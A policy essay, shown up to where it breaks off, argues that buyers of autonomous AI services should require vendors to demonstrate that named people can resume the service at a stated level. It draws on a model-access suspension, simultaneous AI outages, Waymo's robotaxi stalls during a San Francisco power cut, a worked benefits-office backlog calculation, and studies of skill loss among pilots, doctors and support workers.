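# Requiring AI vendors to demonstrate that humans can take over an autonomous service

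## Why buyers plan for the failure of an automated service

An autonomous service is one in which an AI system does most of the work and makes most of the decisions without a person approving each one. The buyer is the public body or firm that purchases the service and answers for it to the public, to customers or to a regulator. The vendor supplies the service under contract, often using an AI model that belongs to someone else. Buyers of computer systems have long had to plan for a supplier's collapse or a technical failure. Autonomous services make that planning harder, because the people who used to do the work may have left by the time they are needed again. Besides a plan, a buyer might therefore want the vendor to switch off the AI system and demonstrate that people can run the service.

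Kansas has a government service of roughly this kind. During the COVID-19 pandemic, calls to the state's Department of Labor jumped from 15,000 to 1.5 million a day, and the department's 1970s technology nearly collapsed. The state then built a new platform in 29 months. According to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026), software now transcribes the calls and carries out "auto-adjudication", and workers focus on cases that need judgment. Training for new employees has fallen from eight weeks to two. This is a gain, but an employee trained for two weeks on the new system may never have decided a routine case without it.

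The American company Upstart runs an AI platform through which banks and other lenders make loans. According to its filing for the second quarter of 2026, its lending partners and institutional investors held about $17 billion of these loans. A lender that relies on such a platform has handed over much of the work of deciding who can borrow. If the platform stopped, the lender would need another way to make those decisions.

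### Three kinds of failure

A buyer has to be able to survive an outage, the loss of the vendor, and harmful operation, each of which requires different preparation. In harmful operation, the system runs as usual, but somebody has to take control away from it because it is doing damage.

A buyer can lose a vendor to bankruptcy or the end of a contract, but also because the vendor loses the right to supply. On June 12, 2026, the US government directed Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, to cut off all foreign nationals from two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that, to comply, the company had to disable both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*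 that the company had restored global access to Fable 5 by July 1. A service that depended on Fable 5 lost access to it for more than two weeks, without useful warning, even though Anthropic was solvent and wanted to keep supplying it. The buyer of such a service might have had a contract only with a vendor that used the model, and none with Anthropic.

Sometimes the buyer ends the arrangement. In March 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at the latest, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion. The dispute was over uses that Anthropic's terms prohibited. In September an appeals court voted two to one to let the removal continue, though a judge in California had already found that the Pentagon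 acted illegally in a parallel case, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). By late June, before either ruling, parts of the National Security Agency had lost access to Mythos 5 because of the dispute, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (2026).

The two cases differ mostly in how much time customers had. An exit plan is a plan for ending a supply contract and moving the service in-house or to another supplier, and 180 days is long enough to find a replacement, move the data and train people in an orderly way. Specialists use the term "stressed exit" for an exit that a supplier's failure or a similar emergency forces on the buyer. The June shutdown put customers in a similar position, with an evening's notice.

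An outage is usually shorter, and the vendor is usually working to end it. On September 3, 2026, three major AI services failed at nearly the same time. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the timings. A routing error kept some users out of OpenAI's ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex for about 34 minutes from 7:43 a.m. Pacific Time, and a second period of errors followed. Anthropic's disruption, which also affected the API that other companies' software uses to access Claude, ended by 9:16 a.m. Some services of Grok, the model from SpaceXAI, were down for about three and a half hours. Walker noted that morning in *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to fail together.

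The coincidence matters because the cheapest fallback for an AI service is another AI service. (A fallback is whatever keeps a service going when its normal means fails, whether that is people, another system or another supplier.) A vendor that had promised to switch from Claude to ChatGPT could have found both faulty on the same morning. SpaceXAI traced its trouble to a computing center in Memphis and apologized to the "compute partners" affected there, so at least some companies were sharing equipment. Nobody has confirmed a common cause across the three providers. Even so, a buyer whose fallback is a second model should want to know what the two models share.

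Harmful operation is harder to deal with because no error page appears. An AI agent, a system that acts on its own through other software, can take an unexpected step toward its users' goal and create a weakness that staff struggle to spot at the time. In *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, Galletti (2026) warns banks that such problems can compound while the agent keeps working in their systems. The article is an opinion piece about a risk, not a record of losses. *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) describes a milder and more ordinary version at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, where a member of Congress said some employees report that claims-processing technology produces incorrect information. The department still has claims processors who can notice the errors, but in a service without them, errors might surface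 only when enough claimants complain.

Someone then has to decide to stop a system that is technically working, and the vendor may disagree that anything is wrong. The buyer also needs a way to stop the AI system, which cannot be taken for granted. StateTech's *State and Local Security Leaders Share How They Handle Vendor AI Use* (2026) reports that Charles Rote, Maine's chief information security officer, told a panel that the state asks vendors for a setting to turn AI off if a security issue arises, but that vendors want to feature AI to sell the product. It also quotes David Resler of GovRAMP, which works on the security of cloud products that governments buy. Resler said that some products offer only on or off, while others let an administrator disable AI for one agency and leave it running for another.

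A buyer that uses a stop function to halt a harmful system also interrupts the service. The people who take over may then have to correct many bad decisions on top of the day's normal work. Harmful operation can therefore require more of them than an ordinary outage does, when the vendor may be least inclined to help.

### Who is left to take over

A buyer that plans to fall back on people has to have those people available. Human takeover capacity measures this exactly, using a minimum level of service, a time limit and a period for which people can keep going, but recent cases show the problem of not having them even without that measurement.

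The Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, ITPro reported. The staff union disputed this, saying that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. Within weeks the bank reversed the cuts, telling Information Age, an Australian technology publication, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The affected workers could keep their jobs, move within the bank or take redundancy. The bank could correct its mistake because those workers were still available. If it had reversed the cuts a year later, after they had taken other jobs, that would not have restored the phone service.

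The US Social Security Administration has gone further in the same direction. Its automated systems handled nearly 2.9 million calls a month in fiscal year 2025, up from about 300,000 the year before, according to an inspector general's audit reported by Fox News. KFF Health News reported that, by the agency's count, its bot handled nearly 41 percent of calls. CBPP's *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage* found that the agency's staff fell by roughly 7,500, or 13 percent, between January 2025 and January 2026. CBPP is a policy institute that opposes the cuts. A plan written in 2024 and based on that year's staffing would now overstate the number of people available, though these figures don't prove that the agency couldn't cope if the bot failed.

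Some officials now give staff shortages as the reason for automating. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the US Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" and said "we just don't have the resources anymore". Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that Rojas would let AI agents do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring of the networks. Those are sensible limits on the damage an agent can do, but they don't establish who would do its work if the department had to switch it off.

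### Who owes what to whom

A buyer that outsources a service hands the work to the vendor but keeps most of the responsibility. A bank that buys an autonomous lending service still owes its customers lawful and competent decisions, and owes its regulator compliance with banking rules. The vendor owes the bank whatever their contract says. If the vendor rents its AI model from a developer, the developer owes duties to the vendor under a separate contract. The customer and the regulator usually have no contract with either company. McKenzie (2026), in *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors*, describes banks as becoming accountable for decision-making systems that they did not design and have no real insight into. A public body is in much the same position, but answers to citizens, courts and a legislature instead of customers and a bank supervisor.

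Contracts can shift some of the cost of a failure back to the vendor. Upstart may have to buy back loans from its lending partners and investors, or compensate them, if for example a loan breaks lending law or turns out to rest on identity theft. It paid $22.6 million under such terms in the second quarter of 2026. But compensation comes after the failure, and a buyer entitled to it may still have nobody to decide the next day's applications. *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions* (Cao, 2026) advises banks to settle in advance who can intervene, as well as the limits of delegation and the consequence of errors.

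### Contracts, outsourcing rules and direct regulation

A buyer or a government has three main instruments for getting a vendor to prepare for failure.

A public buyer has the most direct control over the public contract, which passes through five stages. In the specification, the buyer writes down what it needs. At award, it compares the bids against its published criteria and chooses a vendor. At acceptance, it checks that the delivered service meets the specification before relying on it, and often before paying in full. During performance, the vendor runs the service and the buyer measures it. At termination, the contract expires or one side ends it, subject to any handover duties the parties agreed on.

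A buyer could ask for a demonstration at any of these stages, but it has the most bargaining power early on. After award, the vendor can refuse or charge for anything the contract leaves out, and procurement law commonly restricts large changes to a signed public contract. But services can become more autonomous after award. Rote described integrators pulling AI features into existing systems "even faster than ever before", so a service that people ran at award may be largely automatic two years later. Georgia's contracts require vendors to disclose whether and how they use AI, and GovRAMP notifies participating agencies when generative AI enters a product's data boundary. Buyers learn of changes under both arrangements, but neither requires anyone to show that the service would keep working without the new feature.

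Outsourcing rules apply to regulated firms such as banks. The regulator typically has no general power to command the vendor, so it tells the bank what to secure, and the bank writes matching terms into its contract, such as access for auditors or help with an exit. The vendor takes on these duties only as far as the bank can negotiate them, and a small bank may not get much from a very large technology company.

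Direct regulation doesn't depend on the buyer. The law puts duties on whoever operates a service or supplies a product, and a regulator can enforce them with fines or by withholding a license. For example, an aviation authority can enforce an airline's duties whether or not passengers' tickets mention them. Where such a regime exists, the regulator can ask to see people perform a task.

A requirement's force also depends on the kind of text it appears in. Binding law, such as the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act for financial firms, carries penalties for a breach. Supervisory guidance explains how a regulator interprets the law or what it expects to find. American bank regulators wrote into their own rules in 2021 that guidance does not have the force of law, though examiners are still likely to question a bank closely if it ignores guidance. Model clauses are draft contract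 terms that anyone may copy, change or ignore. European procurement experts have drafted a set for public bodies that buy AI.

These texts bind different parties, so they shouldn't simply be ranked from strong to weak. A statute that binds a bank may never bind its vendor, while a model clause binds the vendor directly, but only once both parties sign it. For takeover, it matters who has to do what, and whether anybody checks by watching it happen. Most of the texts in this field call for a document, such as an exit plan, a continuity plan, or a description of human oversight. It is unclear whether a buyer can use any of these texts to make a vendor show that people can actually resume control.

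## What human takeover capacity is

Human takeover capacity is the ability of identified people to resume a service at a stated minimum level, within a stated time and for a stated period. A buyer has to define what counts as resuming the service before it can ask for proof that people can do it. For example, "The 15 caseworkers on this list can decide every urgent claim, starting within one working day, for four weeks" describes a takeover capacity specifically enough that the claim could be proved false. "Our staff can step in if the AI fails" is too vague because it names nobody and sets no level, time or period.

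Those caseworkers belong to a hypothetical benefits office, and the numbers below are invented. The office receives 2,000 claims each working day. It once had 100 caseworkers who each decided 20 claims a day, which was exactly enough. Now an AI service decides nearly all the claims, and 15 caseworkers work mostly on appeals and unusual cases.

### What the caseworkers would need

If the AI service failed this morning, someone would need the authority to switch it off or declare that it had failed, and the caseworkers would need the legal power to make first decisions on claims. An office that reorganized itself around the AI may have left them with power over appeals only. If only one director can change that, first decisions have to wait until she can be reached.

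The caseworkers also need access to systems and current data. The vendor's platform may hold the claims, the evidence and the only screen for ordering payments. If the platform goes down with the AI, the caseworkers can't see the claims they have the right to decide. A copy from the night before helps, but it lacks any claims filed since then.

Knowledge of unfinished work is separate from access to data, though the two are easily confused. When the AI stops, many claims are partway through. It may have asked one claimant for a payslip and paid another half of what he is due. A caseworker could have every document in both files and still not know that the AI had taken those steps. The caseworker would then ask the first claimant for the payslip again and overpay the second.

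The skill has to be what these people can do this week. Someone who decided 20 claims a day five years ago may manage fewer now, because skill can fade with disuse and the benefit rules have probably changed. Newer staff may never have had the skill.

Finally, there must be enough people, and they must be able to start before the delay does serious harm. Strength in one part doesn't make up for a gap in another, so a hundred skilled caseworkers still can't decide claims if they don't have passwords.

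### How fast a backlog grows

Simple arithmetic shows whether there are enough people:

backlog = (arrivals per day − staff × claims each person decides per day) × days

With the AI off, 15 people who each decide 20 claims a day get through 300 of the 2,000 that arrive. The other 1,700 join a queue, which reaches 17,000 after ten working days. If the AI service then comes back and can decide 2,500 claims a day, the queue shrinks by only 500 a day because new claims keep arriving. Clearing it takes 34 working days, or nearly seven weeks.

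On these figures the office can't resume its old service, but it may be able to resume part of it. If 15% of claims are urgent because the claimant can't pay for food or rent, the office gets 300 urgent claims a day. Fifteen people working at the old pace of 20 claims each can decide all of them. If their pace has fallen to 15 claims each, they can decide only 225, and the office needs 20 people.

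| Caseworkers | Claims each decides per day | All claims waiting after ten days | Urgent claims waiting, if staff take those first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20 | 17,000 | 0 |
| 15 | 15 | 17,750 | 750 |
| 20 | 15 | 17,000 | 0 |
| 75 | 20 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is less certain than it looks, because somebody has to find the urgent claims. If the AI used to sort them, the caseworkers now have to look through all 2,000. At two minutes each, that takes about 67 hours, a full day's work for nine people, which leaves six to decide 300 claims. A checkbox for urgent need on the claim form would remove most of this work, but the office has to add it before the failure.

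A late start also causes a lasting delay. If the caseworkers need a day to get their passwords working, 300 urgent claims pile up. After that they can only keep pace with new urgent claims, so urgent claimants wait an extra day for as long as the AI is off. The formula assumes that claims arrive at a steady rate, but a failure can increase that rate, for example when worried claimants apply twice.

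### Waymo's stalled cars in San Francisco

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had a real surge of this kind on December 20, 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo sells rides directly to the public, with no buyer in between, but it depended on a small group of people to help many machines.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer, but the worker doesn't drive the car. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), these workers give advice that the car's software can use or reject, and about 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. This ratio of about one worker for every 43 cars can work well as long as few cars need help at the same moment.

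Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the taxi service. Some traffic lights had failed by noon, and the cars handled the outages for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the cars began sending remote workers far more requests for confirmation than usual. The workers took longer to reply, and some cars waited at dark intersections for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and quickly moved its cars off the streets. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help.

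Waymo cautions that many things can cause such a stop, including ordinary traffic, and that the car drove on by itself after over 96% of them. Waymo's first public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), stressed that the cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. Traffic could still have been badly disrupted that evening, because a few stationary cars can block a road.

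The city's emergency services had more trouble than the percentages suggest. According to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed for the fire, police and emergency departments, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A stalled Waymo stopped an ambulance on its way to a call. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 p.m., and at 5:55 they were still asking when someone would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. City staff recorded at least four incidents in which first responders moved stalled cars themselves, while Waymo knew of two.

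At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologized and said the surge in requests had delayed both the hotline and the confirmations, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right, because the cars sent requests for help as their designers intended, and too few people were there to respond.

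More people might not have been enough, because takeover capacity was limited in other ways too. Waymo told Congress that only a US-based event response team could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). So most of the remote workers lacked the authority to clear a street, however quickly they answered. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a center that studies law and the internet, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Somebody might have to move certain cars first to untangle them, which is difficult if each remote worker deals with each car separately and doesn't know the state of the unfinished work.

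Waymo has since worked on both sides of the backlog formula. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals jump, and the company can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. Its managers told the March hearing that they could bring in more remote assistance as demand rises and had improved staffing for major incidents, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*

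California also tightened its rules, and since July 1, 2026, companies have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds with someone who knows the car's situation. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) adds that remote workers must be able to immobilize a car and follow first responders' instructions. Companies must also report how long each immobilized car stood in a traffic lane before a person drove it away, which would directly measure one part of takeover.

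The California Public Utilities Commission relied on a written answer from Waymo about how it protects riders during major disruptions. Commission staff asked for this in May 2026, and Waymo described its response teams, operational measures and messages to riders. San Diego's transit agency had objected to Waymo's planned expansion, citing the power cut. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) found the answer responsive, ruled the objection out of scope and approved the expansion on August 14. The staff noted that the motor vehicle department is responsible for road safety.

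ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies after gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that several cars caused traffic jams on November 18 because they couldn't get through flooded streets. A fix for dark traffic lights wouldn't necessarily help in either case, and a company with enough staff to handle one emergency can still have too few for a later one.

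### Safeguards that resemble takeover

The European model clauses for buying AI include wording on a stop function, but stopping the AI leaves the work undone and may not end the disruption at once. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. on the day of the power cut, yet the city's reports of stuck cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) reported that the company halted rides across the Bay Area in the November storm. Passengers could look for a bus or an ordinary taxi, but someone who needs a benefit payment has no other benefits office to try.

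An override changes one decision while the AI carries on with the rest. It suits an isolated mistake, such as one wrongly refused claim. If the AI is refusing every claim from people with two jobs, caseworkers could spend all day overriding it and still fall behind.

Human review, in which a person checks what the AI proposes, can give a buyer false confidence about takeover. Suppose a caseworker approves 200 of the AI's draft decisions a day. The AI has already gathered the evidence, done the calculation and written the letter. Without it, the same caseworker may decide 20 claims a day, so an office that planned its staffing around the reviewing pace would have a tenth of the staff it needed. Waymo's remote workers were closer to reviewers than to drivers, because the car kept driving itself after they gave it an answer.

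A second AI system can handle the full workload, which 15 people can't, and for a short outage it may well be the better fallback. But having one doesn't show that people can take over the service. The second system can also fail at the same time as the first, as the near-simultaneous outages of September 2026 showed. If the office has stopped the first system for making unlawful refusals, it needs someone who can tell whether the second is making them too.

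Switching to another vendor solves a different problem than human takeover and takes far longer. If the benefits office needed six months, or about 125 working days, to choose and install a replacement, its 15 caseworkers would have 212,500 claims waiting by the end. An office that plans to change vendors still needs a way to handle claims until the new system is ready.

### When the vendor's staff take over

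The definition doesn't require the people who take over to work for the buyer. A vendor may employ former caseworkers who know the system better than anyone at the benefits office, and they could be the quickest to step in during an ordinary outage. They count as takeover capacity as long as the contract identifies them and they have the authority and access they need.

The vendor's staff count as takeover capacity only for some failures. If the vendor goes bankrupt, its staff will probably stop work along with its software. In a dispute over whether the AI is doing harm, the buyer would be relying on the other side's employees. A vendor may also promise the same 50 people to 30 customers, which is a reasonable way to cover a fault at one customer but won't work if the AI system fails for all 30 at once. The buyer should therefore ask who else has been promised the same staff.

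Human takeover capacity matters more as the AI does more of the work. Senator Markey's office, which investigated remote assistance at seven self-driving companies in 2026, argued that a car with nobody at the wheel needs far more rigorous safeguards than one with a human backup inside. When nobody is at the wheel, the remote team may be the only human help available.

Sometimes the people who take over have no contract to do so. San Francisco officials and Waymo agree that they rely too much on first responders to move disabled cars, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. A firefighter who moves a robotaxi has taken over in the everyday sense. But Waymo can't count that firefighter as its own capacity, because the fire department also needs them, and needs them most in the kind of emergency that strands cars.

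### When people do the work less well

Caseworkers may make more mistakes than the AI did, or write shorter explanations. This can still count as takeover, because the stated minimum level can cover quality as well as volume. The buyer has to decide which losses of quality it can accept. A plain letter in place of a personal one is probably acceptable, but staff who can't avoid unlawful refusals haven't usefully resumed the service.

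Lower quality can be a deliberate choice. Suppose the benefits office lets caseworkers pay claims provisionally after a short check, and each of them can do 60 such checks a day. Fifteen people then clear 900 claims a day, and the queue after ten days is 11,000 instead of 17,000. But the office has to recheck 9,000 payments later and ask some people for money back. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how badly claimants need the money and how many of the payments are wrong. The office should decide this beforehand, because caseworkers shouldn't be setting payment policy while they work through a backlog.

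### When no person could do the work

Some tasks are too fast for people. A bank's fraud system may have a fraction of a second to approve a card payment. Remote driving has a similar limit. Waymo reports a median delay of about 150 milliseconds each way between a car and its US centers, so a car at 30 miles an hour travels about 13 feet during the round trip, not counting the worker's reaction time. Other tasks are too difficult because the AI finds patterns in more data than any team could read. In either case, the immediate fallback has to be a second system or a safe halt. California requires self-driving companies to describe how their cars reach a "minimal risk condition", and how a car without a driver comes to a controlled stop if it can't reach that condition.

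Someone could conclude that buyers shouldn't require human takeover. A rule that people must be able to do the work would exclude services that are valuable because people can't do it. For other services, the requirement would be expensive. To restore its full service, the benefits office would have to keep 85 more caseworkers than it has now, as many as the AI replaced. Takeover could also be dangerous, since a person who takes control of a system too fast for them may do more harm than if the system had stopped. On this view, a buyer should ask for a safe halt and a tested second system instead of human takeover.

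This objection holds against a requirement that people resume everything, but the definition requires only a stated minimum level, so a buyer can specify a reduced service that people can run. The benefits office can require staff to handle only urgent claims, which takes 15 or 20 people instead of 100. The bank can approve small card payments under a fixed rule while staff phone customers about the large ones. That would be slower and allow more fraud, but people could still buy groceries.

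The robotaxis are a useful test of this reply because the safe halt was part of the problem. A car that stops and waits is safe for its passenger but may be blocking an ambulance. The city needed Waymo's staff to answer the phone and clear the road, which people can do, rather than drive 829 cars by remote control. SFMTA later made a similar request, asking companies to plan how to move their cars quickly out of the way of emergency vehicles and off evacuation routes. A reduced service of that kind could have a measurable target, such as clearing any blocked lane within 15 minutes of a call.

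The reply doesn't work for every system. If a system makes hundreds of corrections a second to keep a machine stable, there may be no slower version of the job for a person to do. The buyer should then require the second system or the safe halt, and call it that. A vendor may also agree to a reduced service so small that it protects nobody, such as a recorded message telling claimants to wait. To avoid this, the buyer can identify who would be hurt first if the service stopped and set the minimum at what they need. The benefits office's minimum of 300 urgent claims a day is set this way, and it stays at 300 even if the office can find only 12 caseworkers.

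## What a written plan proves and what only a test can show

Automation takes away the practice people need to take over from it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made this argument about industrial plants, where computers had begun to control processes that operators used to adjust by hand. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may be a beginner again. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people rarely use it. And operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than an ordinary shift.

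Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, also saw that the first people to watch over an automated plant had usually run it by hand before. The plant depended on their old skills, which their successors would never have the chance to acquire. Classroom teaching wouldn't be enough, because people learn these skills by using them and seeing what happens. Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is doing when they take over. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

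Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Switching to manual gave those operators practice they didn't get when the process ran automatically. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control a plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them a simulator. Operators may need this practice most where the automation works best, since they hardly ever have to step in. For a buyer, this means that if a service has run for two years without an outage, its operators have had no practice at taking over during that time.

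A written plan can go out of date without looking any different. Suppose a benefits office wrote its plan in the week the AI service started, and listed 15 caseworkers who could each decide 20 claims a day. The plan was accurate that week. Two years later, some of the 15 have left and the rest have decided only appeals, but the document is as clear and complete as before, so a reader can't tell whether it still describes the office.

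### Pilots without their computers

How much people forget depends on the kind of skill. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator, turning off different parts of the cockpit automation. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average. Their instrument scanning and control handling were mostly intact, even though only two of them ever practised with all the automation off.

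The pilots had much more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. All 16 had once trained to navigate with radio beacons instead of the flight computer, but none still practised it. When the researchers made them do it, only one pilot flew the whole arrival and the aborted landing that followed without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after aborting the landing.

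The researchers also disabled the system that warns of faulty instruments, without telling the pilots, and then fed them false airspeed readings. Every pilot remarked that something was wrong, and 15 of the 16 worked out what it was. But 15 also slowed down so much that the stall warning went off, half of them four times or more. Diagnosing the failure did not ensure that they could cope with it. Pilots who said they practised with puzzling instruments in their airline's training did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. If so, rehearsing the same outage every year may not prepare people for a different one.

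The study was small and tested each pilot only once, so it shows a gap in skill but not a decline. It also concerns older automation, in a job where people still sit at the controls. The difference between the two kinds of skill is still bad news for the benefits office, because deciding a claim depends almost entirely on memory and judgment.

### Doctors who had worked with AI

The most discussed evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas. After that, the date of each examination determined at random whether the doctor had the AI's help. The study compared examinations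 done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They covered 1,443 patients and 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterward, on days without AI, the rate was 22.4%, a drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

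The clinics had also become much busier. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, which freed capacity for other patients, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the workload could explain the fall, and doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. They may instead have changed their habits. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, which might have settled the question. Detection of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, didn't change.

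With the AI switched on, the doctors in the study found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before the AI was introduced. This result fits either explanation. The doctors may have lost some skill that the AI only partly made up for, or the patients and the pace of work may have changed, so that everyone's rate fell with or without AI.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more in 29.7% of patients before they had the AI and in 30.0% after the researchers took it away. Six doctors did worse afterward, five did better and two stayed the same. The less experienced doctors found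 more polyps while they had the AI, but kept no significant part of the gain.

The two results may be compatible. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A loss of attention or effort might fade once people know that the AI is gone for good. If so, the Polish study better resembles the first days of an outage and the Norwegian trial the weeks that follow, and a buyer has to get through both. The Norwegian trial also doesn't rule out a real decline. The experienced doctors' rate went from 28.3% to 27.2%, but a fall to about 23% would still be just within the margin of error.

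*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of how AI is changing the role of human judgment, calls deskilling "a contested first signal" and notes that pooled studies of earlier technologies mostly suggest the opposite. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting any harm from relying on AI is, and recommends measuring clinicians' performance both with and without the AI.

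### Learning from the AI, or leaning on it

Sometimes people learn from an AI system and keep what they have learned. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support workers whose employer gave them, in stages, an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The system occasionally went down, which accidentally tested whether workers could take over. During these outages, workers who had been using it still outperformed those who never had, according to NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*. They had apparently learned good answers by seeing so many of them.

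This is the most encouraging result for a buyer, since it comes from real outages at a workplace. But the workers had kept answering customers throughout and could accept or ignore each suggestion. Less experienced workers also made most of the overall gains, while the best workers became slightly faster and their quality slipped a little. A benefits office relying on its old experts for a takeover shouldn't expect them to have learned much from the AI.

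In experiments, people who relied on an AI assistant did worse after losing it than people who had worked without one. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Some of them solved problems with an AI assistant for about ten minutes before the researchers removed it without warning. In the first experiment, on fractions, the AI group solved 57% of the last problems and the group without AI solved 74%. The way the researchers excluded weak participants may have exaggerated that gap, so they repeated the experiment with a pretest. The AI group then solved 71% and the other group 77%. On reading questions, the AI group solved 76% and the other group 89%.

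How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second fractions experiment, those who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of problems alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people with no AI. People chose how to use the assistant, so the difference may partly reflect who they were, although the two groups had done about equally well on the pretest. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles: people who requested AI help did worse after it was gone. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers, in which those with access to AI understood code less well than those without it, especially if they used it passively.

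These experiments were short, and Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours. People paid a few dollars to do fractions also have less reason to persist than a caseworker whose claimant can't pay the rent. I would give more weight to the evidence from support workers than to the fraction experiments. But all the studies concern assistants, where a person still does some of the work. In an autonomous service, the staff do none of it because the claims never reach them. None of these studies measured what such staff can do after a year or two.

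This uncertainty matters less to a buyer than to a scientist. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines deskilling as making worse decisions without the AI than the same person would have made if they had never used it. That is the right definition for studying how AI affects people, but it requires a comparison group. The benefits office only needs to know whether its caseworkers can decide 300 urgent claims a day now. A new employee who never learned to decide claims hasn't been deskilled by this definition, but is as unable to help in a takeover as a veteran who has forgotten how.

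### When Ireland's health service lost its computers

People taking over a service may lack things other than skill. On May 14, 2021, criminals used a program called Conti to encrypt computers across Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive. The service shut down all its IT systems in response, which also cut off hospitals the attackers hadn't reached. Its board commissioned the consulting firm PwC to review the incident and published the review that December.

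The attackers had been inside the network for eight weeks, since an employee opened an infected spreadsheet in March. PwC found that the service had no documented plan for recovering its IT from an attack on this scale, except for the system that manages user accounts, so there was no overall recovery plan to rehearse. Continuity plans for care varied from place to place, and few people had expected to lose every system at once for weeks.

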